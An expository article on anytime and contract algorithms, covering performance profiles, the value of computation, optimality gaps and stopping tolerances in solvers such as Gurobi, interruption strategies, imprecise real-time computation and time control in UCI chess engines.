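# Anytime and contract algorithms: leaving the decision to stop computing with the user

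## What are anytime and contract algorithms?

An anytime algorithm is one whose answer improves the longer it runs. Most textbook algorithms give a single answer, and only when they finish. Anytime algorithms suit problems where the perfect answer takes too long and a decent answer soon is useful, as is often the case in route planning, scheduling, medical inference and robot control.

The travelling salesman problem makes a good first case. A salesman has to visit every city on a list once and return home, and wants the shortest round trip. With 50 cities there are about 3 × 10^62 possible tours, so trying them all is hopeless. A simple alternative starts from any tour, even a random one, and improves it by repeatedly swapping two edges, an edge being the direct leg between two neighbouring cities on the tour. The program picks two legs, say from A to B and from C to D, and removes them,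 which leaves the tour in two pieces. Only one other way of joining the pieces gives a single round trip: go from A to C, travel the stretch between B and C backwards, and carry on from B to D. The change in length is

dist(A,C) + dist(B,D) − dist(A,B) − dist(C,D).

If that number is negative, the program keeps the new tour. Otherwise it puts the old legs back and tries another pair. For example, a tour of four cities at the corners of a square with 1 km sides is 4.83 km long if it crosses itself in the middle. One swap replaces the two diagonals with sides of the square, which shortens the tour to 4 km.

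Between any two swaps the program has a complete tour in memory, at least as short as every tour before it. That is why a user can stop it whenever they like. Someone who halts it after a tenth of a second gets a poor tour, someone who waits a minute probably gets a much better one, and nobody gets half a tour. (Left alone, the program halts when no swap helps. The tour it ends with may still not be the shortest, since a further improvement might require changing three legs at once.)

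A user can stop an interruptible algorithm at any moment and get a usable answer, which improves with more running time. A contract algorithm also gives better answers with more time, but it must be given its running time before it starts, and it may return nothing useful if stopped sooner. *Real-Time Robot Deliberation by Compilation and Monitoring of Anytime Algorithms* (Zilberstein, 1994) uses the example of a speech recogniser with three stages. The first classifies the speaker by gender and accent, the second proposes several utterances that would match the sound, and the third checks which of them makes linguistic sense. If the system is told in advance that it has two seconds, it can divide them sensibly among the stages. If it is stopped without warning after half a second, it may have an excellent guess at the speaker's accent but no transcript.

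Contract algorithms are easier to build, as Zilberstein points out, but applications often need interruptible ones. A general construction makes any contract algorithm interruptible but slows it by a constant factor.

The term "anytime algorithm" is used inconsistently. *Meta-Level Control of Anytime Algorithms with Online Performance Prediction* (Svegliato, Wray and Zilberstein, 2018) defines it as an algorithm that returns its current solution when interrupted. This definition, which many other writers share, excludes contract algorithms. When a text covers both kinds, it is safer to use "anytime" for the whole family and "interruptible" or "contract" for its members.

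### Where the idea came from

The term "anytime algorithm" comes from Dean and Boddy (1988), in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*. Their leading example is a robot that has to classify objects on a conveyor belt before they reach the end. A partition hides part of the belt, and someone behind it puts objects down at irregular intervals. The longer the robot analyses an image, the more likely it is to classify the object correctly, but the time available varies because the belt may speed up or three objects may arrive together. A procedure that returns nothing until a fixed time has passed, and never improves its answer after that, does well only if the time available hardly varies. So they asked for algorithms that a scheduler can suspend and resume with negligible overhead, that return some answer whenever they are stopped, and whose answers improve over time in a well-behaved way.

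A year earlier, Eric Horvitz, then in medical computing at Stanford, had developed a similar idea from decision theory. In *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, Horvitz (1987) objected to the habit in complexity theory of treating a computation as worthless unless it produces a full solution. He wanted methods whose partial results have partial value, an approach he later called flexible computation. Dean and Boddy described his framework as more general than theirs and its conclusions as compatible with their own. Stuart Russell and Shlomo Zilberstein added the distinction between interruptible and contract algorithms in 1991.

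In both founding examples, the computation stops without a person interrupting it. The belt sets the robot's deadline, and in Horvitz's hospital case, described below, the system works from preferences that a physician supplied beforehand. Zilberstein wrote more directly about users, observing that people had always interrupted programs, either because they no longer wanted the result or to make room for something more urgent. With an anytime algorithm, they can also interrupt because the result is already good enough for them.

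### What "better" means

Zilberstein lists three measures of quality that have proved useful. Certainty is the chance that the answer is right. In a common randomised test for prime numbers, a composite number has at most a one-in-four chance of passing any one round, so it has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing ten. Accuracy is closeness to the exact answer. The series 1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/24 + …, which sums to e (about 2.718), gives 2.667 after four terms, 2.708 after five and 2.717 after six. Specificity is the level of detail. A route planner might first name the regions to cross, then the main roads, then the streets, with each version correct at its level of detail. He thought a single measure for all algorithms impractical, because different algorithms approach the exact result in completely different ways.

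In a 1996 survey, Zilberstein listed seven properties that a designer would want an anytime algorithm to have. The definition doesn't require them, and many useful algorithms lack one or two.

The quality of a solution is measurable if someone can determine it precisely, even if that takes a great deal of work long after the run, and recognisable if the program can determine it with little computation while still running. Successive guesses at the square root of 2 have recognisable quality, because the program can square the current guess and compare the result with 2. The salesman's tour does not. A natural measure of its quality, which Svegliato and colleagues give as the ideal, is the length of the best possible tour divided by the length of the current one. The program can calculate the current tour's length during the run, but finding the best possible length means solving the whole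 problem. An exact solver can do that later, which makes the quality measurable, but too late to help a user decide whether to keep waiting.

A user who watches the program shorten the tour from 1,200 km to 1,080 km can see progress, but not how much shorter the tour could still get. A lower bound limits that uncertainty. If a quick calculation proves that no tour can be shorter than 1,000 km, the user knows that the current one is at most 8 per cent too long and can use that to decide whether to stop.

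Monotonicity means that the quality never falls as time passes. The edge-swapping program has it because it rejects every swap that lengthens the tour. A program that sometimes accepts a worse tour, in order to escape a dead end, can restore monotonicity by storing the best tour so far and returning that one. (It only needs to compare two lengths to do this, so it can manage without knowing how far either is from the optimum.)

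Consistency means that the running time is a good guide to the quality of the result. If ten seconds of edge-swapping gave a tour 3 per cent too long on one map and 30 per cent too long on a similar one, a user who allowed ten seconds would have little idea how good the tour would be. Diminishing returns means that the large improvements come early. A random tour has many long crossing legs, so nearly any sensible swap helps, but after a thousand good swaps the program may search for a while to save a few hundred metres. Zilberstein's simulated robot planner, for example, produced paths about 10 per cent longer than the shortest in roughly 30 per cent of the time a standard search took.

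The last two properties are interruptibility and preemptibility. Interruptibility means the user can stop the run at any moment and still get some answer. The edge-swapper has this property, but the three-stage speech recogniser does not. Preemptibility means the user can pause the run and continue it later with little overhead. For example, a user can save the tour to a file on Friday and resume swapping on Monday, losing only the seconds it takes to read the file.

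### What waiting costs

Quality alone never gives a reason to stop, since under monotonicity more time cannot hurt. The reason has to come from the user's situation. Svegliato and colleagues write the worth of an answer as a time-dependent utility function U(q, t), the value of having an answer of quality q at time t. Often it splits into two parts:

U(q, t) = U_I(q) − U_C(t)

Here U_I(q) is the value of the answer if time did not matter, and U_C(t) is the cost of time, which is what the user loses by waiting or tying up the machine. The value of computation is the expected gain in utility from one more piece of computation, minus the cost of that computation. In Zilberstein's version, the program should run for another interval Δt as long as the expected utility at t + Δt exceeds the expected utility now.

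Suppose a perfect answer is worth 100 units, quality after t seconds is 1 − e^(−0.1t), and each second of waiting reduces the user's utility by 1 unit. The first second adds 8.5 units net, and the eleventh adds about 2.5. The net gain from continuing falls to zero after about 23 seconds, when quality is 0.9 and utility is 90 − 23 = 67. If each second instead reduces utility by 2 units, the best time to stop is about 16 seconds, and if it reduces utility by 0.1 units, the best time is about 46 seconds. The algorithm is the same in all three cases, but the best stopping time depends on how much waiting matters to the user, and the program doesn't have that information unless someone supplies it.

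Zilberstein proved that the rule of looking one step ahead is optimal, for very short intervals, when the value of the answer rises with diminishing returns and the cost of time rises at a steady or growing rate. If progress comes in jumps with flat stretches between them, the rule stops on the first flat stretch and misses the next jump, which is the main practical reason to want diminishing returns.

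The loss from delay can be modelled by multiplication instead of subtraction. In Horvitz's example, a patient in intensive care is short of breath, and a computer is estimating the probability of a condition that calls for a costly treatment. A physician has specified in advance how quickly an answer loses value in this situation, as a factor that falls from one towards zero. The product of this factor and the value of the estimate rises, peaks and then declines. After the peak, more computing still makes the estimate more precise, but the delay harms the patient more than the added precision helps.

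### Stopping, selection and allocation

Computation control covers the decisions made while a program runs: stopping (how long to compute), selection (which step to perform next) and allocation (how to divide time among the parts). Stopping is the most familiar of these. *Metareasoning*, an introduction to the study of reasoning about reasoning, presents the choice between acting and thinking further as the most basic decision in the classical work.

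For decades, the literature has at least distinguished choosing which computations to run from deciding when to stop. In *Principles of Metalevel Control*, Hay asks which computations will best inform a decision and, separately, how long to think before acting. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026), on AI agents that operate graphical interfaces, still separates the same two questions.

*Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of selection. A tornado is approaching, and an emergency manager must decide which cities to evacuate. Each run of a slow simulation gives a noisy estimate of the damage to one city. There is no time to simulate every city thoroughly, so the manager must choose which cities to simulate further. Another run is more useful for a borderline city, where it might change the decision, than for one that is almost certainly safe.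 In the salesman program, selection is the choice of which two legs to try next.

For allocation, go back to the conveyor belt with several objects on it. If each object's profile shows diminishing returns, Dean and Boddy found, a near-optimal schedule gives each small slice of processor time to the object for which it promises the largest gain, among those whose deadlines still allow it. Zilberstein works out a case with two modules in sequence, such as diagnosis followed by treatment in an automated repair system. If their qualities after t seconds are 1 − e^(−λ₁t) and 1 − e^(−λ₂t), and the quality of the whole is the sum, then out of a total time T the first module should get

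x = (ln λ₁ − ln λ₂ + λ₂T) / (λ₁ + λ₂).

With λ₁ = 0.2 and λ₂ = 0.1, the first module should get 5.6 seconds out of a total of 10 (56%), but 12.3 seconds out of a total of 30 (41%). The right division depends on the total, so a program may divide its time incorrectly if it isn't told in advance when the user will stop it.

*Effort Allocation for Deadline-Aware Task and Motion Planning* (2024) cannot use the conventional value of computation, because its planner has to fit a sequence of computations inside one deadline. Time spent on one computation leaves less for the others, so valuing each one separately gives the wrong answer.

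The decisions interact in Horvitz's hospital too. The system there can estimate the probability by stochastic simulation, which starts slowly but is better in the long run, or with a simplified model, which improves quickly and then levels off. At first, simulation is the better choice. When the patient's oxygen drops and delay becomes far more harmful, the simplified model is better, even if each method stops at its own best moment. A physician who could only interrupt the simulation earlier would therefore do worse than one who could also switch methods.

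This is why I think Hawes, who writes about planning for believable characters, goes too far when he says that an anytime planner gives the agent using it complete control over planning. Being able to interrupt the planner gives the agent control over when it stops, but selection and allocation stay wherever the designer put them, usually inside the program.

It would be hard to leave the choice of which computations to run to the user. Conitzer and Sandholm (2003), in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, proved that choosing a limited number of deliberation or information-gathering steps is PSPACE-hard in general, so it almost certainly has no efficient general solution. A user also couldn't make these choices by hand several thousand times a second. Stopping takes only one decision, and the most important thing to know when making it is how much a delay matters,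 which the user often knows best.

In the formal model that Callaway and colleagues use, the program chooses between stopping and the available computations. Stopping has a value of zero, and the ideal program stops when no computation would help enough to justify the resources it uses. If a user or an outside program decides when to stop, the original program still chooses which computations to run. The question is how much of the benefit of controlling computation is then lost.

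## What does a performance profile tell the user?

A user deciding whether to wait another minute needs some idea of what that minute will bring. A performance profile describes the answer quality to expect from an algorithm as a function of running time, usually on the basis of earlier runs on similar problems. (People who benchmark solvers use the same phrase for something else. In the documentation of the *Performance Profile Benchmarking Tool* (2024), for example, it means a graph that compares several solvers across a set of test problems.)

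### Making a profile

*Anytime Algorithm Development Tools* (Grass and Zilberstein, 1995) describes a system that makes profiles automatically. The programmer supplies the algorithm, a function that scores its answers, and a function that generates random problems, which should resemble the ones the algorithm will meet in use. The system first solves a few problems to estimate how long the algorithm takes to finish, which sets the scale of the time axis. Then it generates many more problems and runs the algorithm on each in small slices of time, recording the quality of the answer after every slice until the run ends.

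A quality map plots all the measurements as points, with time on the horizontal axis and quality on the vertical axis. Zilberstein's 1996 survey includes one for random traveling salesman problems with 50 cities, where quality is the percentage by which the program has shortened its starting tour. The program can calculate this percentage during the run, but the percentage doesn't show how much shorter the tour could still get.

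Someone can turn the map into a profile by fitting a curve through the average quality at each time, or by cutting both axes into intervals and counting the points in each cell. Grass and Zilberstein do the second for a quick-sort program that sorts lists of 200 numbers into descending order. They use 200 trials and a 20-by-20 grid, so the profile holds only 400 counts. Dividing each count by the total for its column gives the probability of each quality level at that time.

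The scoring function needs to be chosen carefully. Quality in the sorting example is the percentage of numbers that are smaller than their left-hand neighbour, so a random list scores about 50 and a sorted one 100. If the two halves of a list are each in order but swapped, only one number is larger than its left-hand neighbour. The list therefore scores over 99, even though every number is 100 places from where it belongs. A user who stopped the algorithm at that point and took the first ten numbers as the ten largest would get all ten wrong.

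### What each kind of profile can predict

The simplest kind of performance profile is the expected profile Q(t), the average quality of the answer after t seconds. Dean and Boddy's original profiles were of this kind, and *Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data* (2026) uses it for language models, with tokens (the word fragments a model generates) in place of seconds. A user can estimate from it how good an answer will be after ten seconds, and whether it would be much better after twenty.

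An average can mislead when quality improves in jumps. Suppose a school timetabling program offers a timetable with clashes, of quality 0.2, until it finds one without clashes, of quality 1. If it is equally likely to find that timetable at any moment in the first ten seconds, the expected profile over that period is a straight line, Q(t) = 0.2 + 0.08t. The profile gives 0.6 at five seconds, although the quality in any single run is either 0.2 or 1.

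A probabilistic profile, Pr(q | t), gives the probability of each quality q after t seconds. For the timetable program, it gives an even chance of 0.2 or 1 after five seconds. A school that can't use a timetable with clashes can see that five seconds gives it a 50 per cent chance of success and nine seconds a 90 per cent chance. Hansen and Zilberstein (2001), in *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms*, use this kind of profile to choose a running time in advance. For each possible time they multiply the utility of every quality level by its probability, add up the results, and take the time with the highest total:

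t* = argmax_t Σ_i Pr(q_i | t) U(q_i, t).

This can give a different answer from the expected profile whenever utility isn't simply proportional to quality, as it isn't for the school.

Researchers who compare optimisation algorithms now often plot the empirical attainment function, a close relative of the probabilistic profile. It gives the share of runs that had reached at least a certain quality by a certain time. They need such a plot because they often don't know how much time the eventual user will have, as Wurth, Stegherr and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pareto-Optimal Anytime Algorithms via Bayesian Racing*. Reducing the curve to one number hides which algorithm is better for a user with little time.

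A conditional profile, Pr(q_out | q_in, t), gives the probability of each output quality for a given input quality and time. Neither of the other kinds of profile takes the input into account. Zilberstein draws a simpler version of the conditional profile as a family of curves, one for each input quality. Grass and Zilberstein's example is a program that picks as many non-overlapping jobs as it can from a list that a sorting program should already have put in order of finishing time. They ran it on lists with six levels of sortedness and found that its results varied much more when the list was badly sorted. With a conditional profile, a user can predict how giving an earlier stage less time will affect the final answer.

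Conditional profiles also let developers calculate the profile of a whole system from those of its parts, without running the whole system hundreds of times. For a given total time, Grass and Zilberstein's tool tries various ways of dividing it between sorting and selecting. For each division, it looks up how well sorted the list is likely to be and how good the second program's result usually is with such a list, then it keeps the best division. The user sees a single curve for the pair. Zilberstein proved that finding the best division for larger systems is NP-complete in general, so no known method is fast in every case. The problem becomes easy if each part takes only a few inputs, does better with better inputs, and passes its result to only one other part.

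All of these profiles are fixed before the run starts. A dynamic profile, Pr(q_j | q_i, Δt), gives the probability of moving from the current quality q_i to quality q_j if the run continues for a further Δt, so a user can revise the forecast during the run. If the timetable already has no clashes, running longer cannot improve it, and the user can stop before the nine seconds are up.

However, the forecast depends only on the current quality, not on how the run reached it. Suppose someone checks 100 runs of the timetable program at the start of each second. The first check finds 100 timetables with clashes, the second about 90, the third 80 and so on, for a total of 550 over ten checks. In 100 of these cases the program succeeds within the next second, so the dynamic profile gives an 18 per cent chance of success per second. The actual chance is 10 per cent in the first second and 100 per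 cent in the tenth. A user who relies on the profile might therefore give up after nine seconds, just before the program succeeds.

Hansen and Zilberstein accept that forecasting from current quality alone is a simplification, but they think it usually works well when the program can easily determine that quality. Tour length alone is a poor guide to quality because the shortest possible tour differs from map to map. When the program can't determine the true quality, they suggest using a proven limit on the error instead.

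*Using performance profile trees to improve deliberation control* (Larson and Sandholm, 2004) describes a profile tree, which keeps the history of a run. Each node is an answer at a particular time, and each branch is labelled with the fraction of past runs that took it. The current run follows a path down the tree, and the forecast uses only the branches below its latest node. For the timetable program, the node for "nine seconds, still clashes" has one branch, which leads to success.

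More often, the tree helps to separate runs that currently look the same. Two delivery plans might have equal costs after ten seconds, but one plan's cost hasn't changed for six seconds, while the other's was falling steadily until a moment ago. The second has better prospects of improving, which a forecast based only on current quality can't show. The nodes in Larson and Sandholm's tree can also record other facts about an answer, such as the slack in a schedule, which often predicts further improvement well.

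A tree this detailed requires a lot of data. In their delivery problem, with 1,943 time steps and 551 quality levels, the number of conceivable paths has more than 5,000 digits. They only had to store the paths that 1,000 training runs took, which came to fewer than two million branches, and the tree guided stopping better than the simpler profiles in their tests. But the runs spread out quickly. If they split evenly three ways at each of six steps, 1,000 runs leave fewer than two on each branch, too few to estimate a probability reliably.

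### From a profile to a stopping time

Suppose a perfect answer is worth 1, the expected profile is Q(t) = 1 − e^(−λt), and each second costs the user c. A larger λ means faster improvement. Utility after t seconds is

U(t) = 1 − e^(−λt) − ct.

Quality rises at a rate of λe^(−λt) per second and the cost rises at c. The best time to stop is when the two are equal, since before that another moment adds more than it costs, and afterwards it adds less. Setting λe^(−λt) = c and solving for t gives

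t* = ln(λ/c) / λ.

With λ = 1 and c = 0.02, t* is ln 50, or 3.9 seconds. Quality is then 0.98, and subtracting 0.08 for the wait leaves a utility of 0.90. (The 23 seconds in the earlier example come from the same formula, with λ = 0.1 and c = 0.01.) If c is at least as large as λ, any computing lowers utility, and the user should act at once on the answer already available.

The user doesn't need to know precisely how quickly waiting reduces utility. If the true rate is 0.02 per second, someone who thinks it is 0.04 stops after 3.2 seconds, and someone who thinks it is 0.01 stops after 4.6. Both lose less than 0.01 of utility, because the utility curve is nearly flat around its peak. Larger errors matter more, especially when they make the user stop too early. Stopping two seconds too early loses about 0.09, while stopping two seconds too late loses about 0.02. With a profile of this shape,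 a user in doubt should probably wait a little longer.

### Where profiles fail

That calculation assumes that the problem at hand behaves like the average one. If the algorithm improves its answer half as fast as average on this problem, so that λ is 0.5, a user who stops at 3.9 seconds gets a utility of 0.78, while waiting 6.4 seconds would have given 0.83. This loss is several times larger than the loss from misjudging the cost of time by a factor of two, and the user cannot predict it from the average curve.

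Svegliato and colleagues make this objection and several others. Another is that a profile often requires more than a thousand completed runs, which can take days or weeks. If each run takes ten minutes, a thousand runs one after another take about a week. Each run has to finish because scoring the earlier answers usually requires the best possible one. Profiles of this kind are therefore hardest to make for problems that take too long to solve, where a user would most like to know when to stop.

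A profile also goes out of date when someone changes the algorithm, the machine or the type of problem. A computer twice as fast doubles λ, which moves the best stopping time in the example from 3.9 seconds to 2.3. That error is easy to correct by rescaling the time axis. A change to the algorithm may also change the shape of the curve, and the only remedy is to run the tests again.

Svegliato and colleagues' last objection is that whoever makes the profile has to choose test problems by guessing what users will ask for. Larson and Sandholm could draw theirs from the records of a real dispatch centre with 15 trucks and 300 deliveries. But each of their problems had 60 deliveries, so if the centre took on a large new customer and had to plan 120 at a time, the old profile would probably greatly overestimate how quickly the plans improve.

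### A guarantee for the problem at hand

Some programs can prove how far their current answer could be from the best one. The most widely used are probably mixed-integer solvers, which minimise or maximise a quantity when some of the variables, such as the number of depots to open, must be whole numbers. They usually use a method called branch and bound. To find the cheapest plan, the solver first ignores the whole-number requirement, which makes the problem much easier and gives a cost that no real plan can beat. Then it splits the problem, say into plans with a depot in Lyon and plans without one, and calculates such a bound for each part. If the bound for a part is no lower than the cost of the best plan found so far, the solver can discard that part. As the solver runs, it finds cheaper plans, and the lower bound on the cost of any plan rises towards the cost of the best one found.

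The distance between them is the optimality gap. Gurobi's *What is the MIPGap*, a help page for a leading commercial solver, defines it as

gap = |bound − best value found| / |best value found|.

If the best plan so far costs 1,080 and no plan can cost less than 1,000, the gap is 7.4 per cent. If quality is defined as the lowest possible cost divided by the current cost, the gap is the most by which the current plan's quality could fall short of the optimum. This guarantee is calculated from this problem alone, so it holds even if the problem is unusual or the machine is old.

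A user can set a time limit, a gap tolerance or both. Suppose a transport firm has profiled its weekly planning problem, and the curve fits the formula above with λ = 1 and c = 0.02, this time per minute. The best stopping time is 3.9 minutes, or 235 seconds. At that point the expected shortfall is c/λ, or 2 per cent, which makes 2 per cent a reasonable tolerance as well. In Gurobi's Python interface the firm would write:

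```
model.Params.TimeLimit = 235
model.Params.MIPGap = 0.02
model.optimize()
```

The solver stops as soon as it reaches either limit. Gurobi's *MIPGap* page gives a default tolerance of 0.0001, or 0.01 per cent. Its *Parameter Groups* page lists alternatives, including an absolute tolerance, a limit on computational work instead of seconds, and a target value at which to stop. A short routine that runs during the solve can also change the time limit, for example to extend it while the best plan is still expensive.

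A run can exceed its time limit, because the solver may not check the time until well after the limit has passed. The final status can also mislead. The solver reports "optimal" when it reaches its gap tolerance, even if the tolerance was 2 per cent and a better plan exists, and it reports a non-optimal status when it reaches its time limit, even if its plan happens to be the best possible. A user should therefore look at the gap as well as the status. With a short time limit, the user should also check that the solver has found a plan at all.

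Sometimes the user can decide whether to stop from the gap alone. On a plan that costs €2 million, a gap of 0.01 per cent is €200. If another hour's delay costs €500, the user can stop without consulting a profile, since even a perfect plan would save less than that. If the gap is 2 per cent, or €40,000, the user needs some idea of how much of it another hour of computing is likely to save.

The gap doesn't help with that, because it gives only the most the solution could still improve, and the actual room for improvement may be far smaller. Gurobi describes cases where the solver already has the best possible solution while the gap is still 40 per cent, and spends the rest of the run proving that the solution is optimal. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Causal Additive Models with Optimization and Statistical Guarantees* (2025), which uses a solver to work out which variables in a data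 set influence which others, also reports that the solution gets close to the optimum quickly while the bound lags behind. Its method therefore lets the user choose an absolute tolerance and stops when the result is guaranteed to be within that distance of the optimum.

*Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (Clarke and Stellato, 2026) presents a method meant to avoid the time a solver spends proving that a solution it has already found is the best. In one example, choosing which lines to switch off in a power grid, the solver finds the best solution after about 57 seconds but takes nearly 120 to prove it. Clarke and Stellato train a neural network on 800 solved problems of the same type to estimate the true gap between the current solution and the best one, using the state of the solver, including its bounds and the time elapsed. The program stops when the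 estimate falls below a threshold.

The threshold is set using solved problems that played no part in the training, usually 100 of them. For a 95 per cent guarantee, it is the highest threshold that would have stopped at least 96 of the 100 runs with a solution within 0.1 per cent of the best. A new problem of the same type then has at least a 95 per cent chance of ending that close. On five of six types of problem, stopping early cut Gurobi's solving time by 66 to 95 per cent. On the sixth it saved only 8 per cent, because once the solver finds a good solution there, it needs little extra time to prove that the solution is good.

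Like a profile, the method needs hundreds of solved problems first, and its guarantee applies to the whole mix of problems, not to any single problem. If one problem in ten starts to come from a new source, the guaranteed success rate can fall from 95 per cent to 85. Even then, the gap that the solver proves for each problem remains valid.

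## What happens when a computation is interrupted?

A profile or a proven gap helps a user decide when to stop. A program can respond to a stop request in at least five ways: return the best answer so far, return the latest answer, suspend the work for later, finish the current step first, or discard the work.

### Five kinds of stopping

To return the best answer so far, a program has to store one complete answer and its score, separately from whatever it is currently trying. *Triangle Search* (Lemons, Ruml and colleagues) gives pseudocode for a planning program that does this. The stored plan, or incumbent, starts as a placeholder with infinite cost. Whenever the search completes a lower-cost plan, it replaces the incumbent and reports the new plan to the user. (The incumbent also speeds up the search, which can drop any partial plan that would cost at least as much.) The program can respond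 to a stop almost instantly because the answer is already in memory. The stored plan never gets worse, but a user who stops the search before it completes its first plan gets only the placeholder.

Returning the latest answer is just as quick and needs no extra storage. The user gets a complete answer, although an earlier one may have been better. That risk is worth taking when later answers use more information. For example, a phone that works out its position from satellite signals should report its latest estimate, because it usually can't tell whether an earlier one was more accurate, and its owner may have moved since.

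Suspending a program preserves its work but doesn't necessarily give the user an answer. The program has to store everything it needs to continue. The edge-swapping program stores the current tour and the pairs of legs it has already tried. A branch-and-bound solver stores a list of the parts of the problem it still has to search, and this list can fill gigabytes. An operating system can pause a program within milliseconds by leaving this data in memory, but copying it to disk may take minutes.

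Finishing the current step before stopping suits programs whose half-finished steps are useless. A backup program, for example, might finish copying the current file so that every file in the backup is complete. This approach needs no extra storage, but the user may have to wait as long as the longest step takes. When steps vary in length, the average wait is more than half the average step, because an interruption is more likely to arrive during a long step than a short one. If steps of one second and nine seconds alternate, half the average step is 2.5 seconds, but nine out of ten interruptions arrive during a nine-second step, so the average wait is 4.1 seconds.

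Discarding the work is quick and needs no storage, as long as the program has changed nothing outside its own memory. The user gets no answer but can rely on everything being as it was before. If someone stops a contract algorithm early, discarding its work may be the best option available. People often want this anyway, for instance when they have started the wrong job.

A hard interrupt is an order to answer at once. A soft interrupt is a request, made while the program is running, to finish sooner, for example by cutting a solver's time limit from an hour to ten minutes. The program can then use the remaining time differently, perhaps by dropping a slow method and improving the answer it already has, but only if its designer has provided for this. Both kinds also occur with language models that reason in text before they answer.

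### Knowing which answer is best

Storing the best answer so far keeps a travelling salesman's tour from getting worse, because the program can compare lengths, but it doesn't work for every algorithm. Although the stored score never falls, the answer can still get worse if a better score doesn't always mean a better answer. The method therefore depends on recognisable quality, or at least on the program being able to tell which of two answers is better.

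Newton's method for solving an equation f(x) = 0 shows what can go wrong. It starts from a guess x and repeatedly replaces it with x − f(x)/f′(x), where f′ is the slope of f. Take f(x) = x³ − 2x + 2, whose only real root is about −1.77. From a first guess of 0, the method moves to 0 − 2/(−2) = 1. The program can't calculate how far either guess is from the root, because it doesn't have the root yet, so it might score each guess by how close f(x) is to zero. Since f(0) = 2 and f(1) = 1, it stores 1 as the best answer so far. The distance from the root has grown from 1.77 to 2.77. (The next guess is 0 again, and the method alternates between the two for ever.)

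Sometimes a program should return its latest answer even though an earlier one had a higher score. Suppose a chess program looks 12 half-moves ahead (a half-move is one move by one player) and scores a knight move at two pawns ahead. Looking 13 half-moves ahead, it finds that the knight move loses a rook, and switches to a quieter move worth half a pawn. If it kept the answer with the highest score so far, it would play the knight move.

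### Mandatory and optional parts

In some systems a late answer counts as a failure, however good it is. Jane Liu and her colleagues at the University of Illinois developed imprecise computation for these systems at about the same time as Dean and Boddy were working on anytime algorithms. It lets a scheduler stop a task once the task has produced an acceptable result. *On-Line Scheduling for Checkpointing Imprecise Computation* (Bettati, Bowen and Chung, 1993) divides a task of length τ into a mandatory part of length m, which produces an acceptable result, and an optional part of length τ − m, which improves it. At the deadline the system discards any unfinished work, and a timing fault occurs if that includes any of the mandatory part.

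Liu, Lin and Natarajan, in *Scheduling Real-Time, Periodic Jobs Using Imprecise Results*, define the correctness of the result after t units of time:

C(t) = 0 if t < m, c(t) if m ≤ t < τ, and 1 if t ≥ τ,

where c(t) lies between 0 and 1 and never falls. So an imprecise computation is interruptible only after time m. A user who stops it before then gets nothing acceptable.

Dividing tasks into mandatory and optional parts lets a processor take on more work than it could finish. Suppose three tasks have to run every 100 milliseconds and need 50, 40 and 30 milliseconds to finish. Together they need 120 milliseconds, so one would always be late. If their mandatory parts take 20, 20 and 10 milliseconds, the scheduler can guarantee all three and still has 50 milliseconds to divide among 70 milliseconds of optional work. Liu and her co-authors give the example of a job that receives, enhances and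 transmits video frames. Less enhancement makes the picture worse, but many applications can tolerate that, and the next frame soon replaces a poor one. *Imprecise computations* (Liu, Shih and colleagues, 1994) also proposes the technique for temporary overloads and for recovery from failures.

Concord, a prototype system, can return an approximate result when a computation is stopped early. Each service has a procedure that does the computing and a supervisor that runs alongside it. The programmer marks the points at which the supervisor should record the current result and its error indicators, which are numbers for judging how far off the result may be. For Newton's method, these are the size of the last change and an estimate of the error. If the scheduler ends the procedure early, the supervisor passes the last recorded result and its indicators to the program that requested it, which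 then decides whether the result is good enough. If the scheduler only pauses the procedure, that program receives nothing yet.

*CONCORD* (Lin, Natarajan and colleagues, 1987) describes the supervisor as returning the best result, while the scheduling paper describes it as returning the latest recorded one. These are the same if the supervisor records only improvements, which the programmer can arrange by setting conditions that the error indicators must meet. Liu and colleagues conclude that the recorded results then become steadily more correct, even if the procedure's own results sometimes get worse. That is true only if the indicators follow the real error, which they might not in the Newton example above.

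In Concord, the scheduler decides when to stop a computation, and the program that requested it decides whether to accept the result. The programmer limits both decisions in advance by choosing which parts of the computation are mandatory.

### A chess engine with three kinds of time limit

The Universal Chess Interface (UCI) lets the same program work under several different stopping arrangements. It is a set of text commands that connect a chess engine, the program that calculates moves, to the program that displays the board. Stefan Meyer-Kahlen designed it with Rudolf Huber, and Meyer-Kahlen (2000), in *UCI (=universal chess interface)*, published the first description. In the later *Description of the universal chess interface (UCI)* (2006), every search begins with the command "go" and ends when the engine sends "bestmove" and its chosen move. The words after "go" determine who decides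 when to stop:

```
go infinite
go movetime 10000
go wtime 300000 btime 300000 winc 2000 binc 2000
```

With the "go infinite" command, the user decides when the search ends. The chess engine reports its best line of play and its score as it searches, and it must not end the search until the interface sends "stop", even if it has nothing left to search. If the open-source engine Stockfish reaches its maximum depth before then, it waits in a loop.

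With "go movetime 10000", the user decides in advance how long the engine should search. The specification requires exactly 10,000 milliseconds, but not every engine complies. In a forum thread, *UCI pondering or infinite search*, someone gave two engines a position with checkmate in one move. The CT800 engine searched for the full ten seconds, while Deep Shredder 13 answered after 0.6 seconds because it had reached its maximum depth. One participant argued that an engine may answer early in this mode if it has nothing left to search, but that doing so under "go infinite" breaks the rules. On this view, "go movetime" lets the user set the maximum search time and the engine stop sooner.

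The third command tells the engine that each player has five minutes left and gains two seconds per move, and lets the engine decide when to stop searching. When they had a clock to manage, both engines in the forum test found the checkmate and answered within 0.013 seconds. A 2025 version of Stockfish sets a target time for each move, then extends it if its evaluation of the position is falling or its preferred move keeps changing. It shortens the target if the same move has stayed on top for many rounds of search, and it allows at most half a second if only one move is legal. To save time for harder positions, it can stop after about two thirds of the target time if more than 97 per cent of its effort has gone into a single move.

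During the opponent's turn, the engine can also search in "go ponder" mode, which assumes that the opponent will make a particular move. The opponent effectively decides when that search ends. If the opponent makes the expected move, the engine continues with its normal time limit. Otherwise, the interface can send "stop" and give the engine the new position.

The interface can send "stop" in every mode, because the specification requires engines to process commands even while searching. A user who leaves the timing to the engine can therefore still overrule it. Stockfish responds quickly because it checks for a stop at almost every position it examines. It checks the clock about once every 512 positions, or roughly every half a millisecond at a million positions a second. But a time limit takes effect only after the engine has completed its first round of search, which therefore serves as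 a mandatory part.

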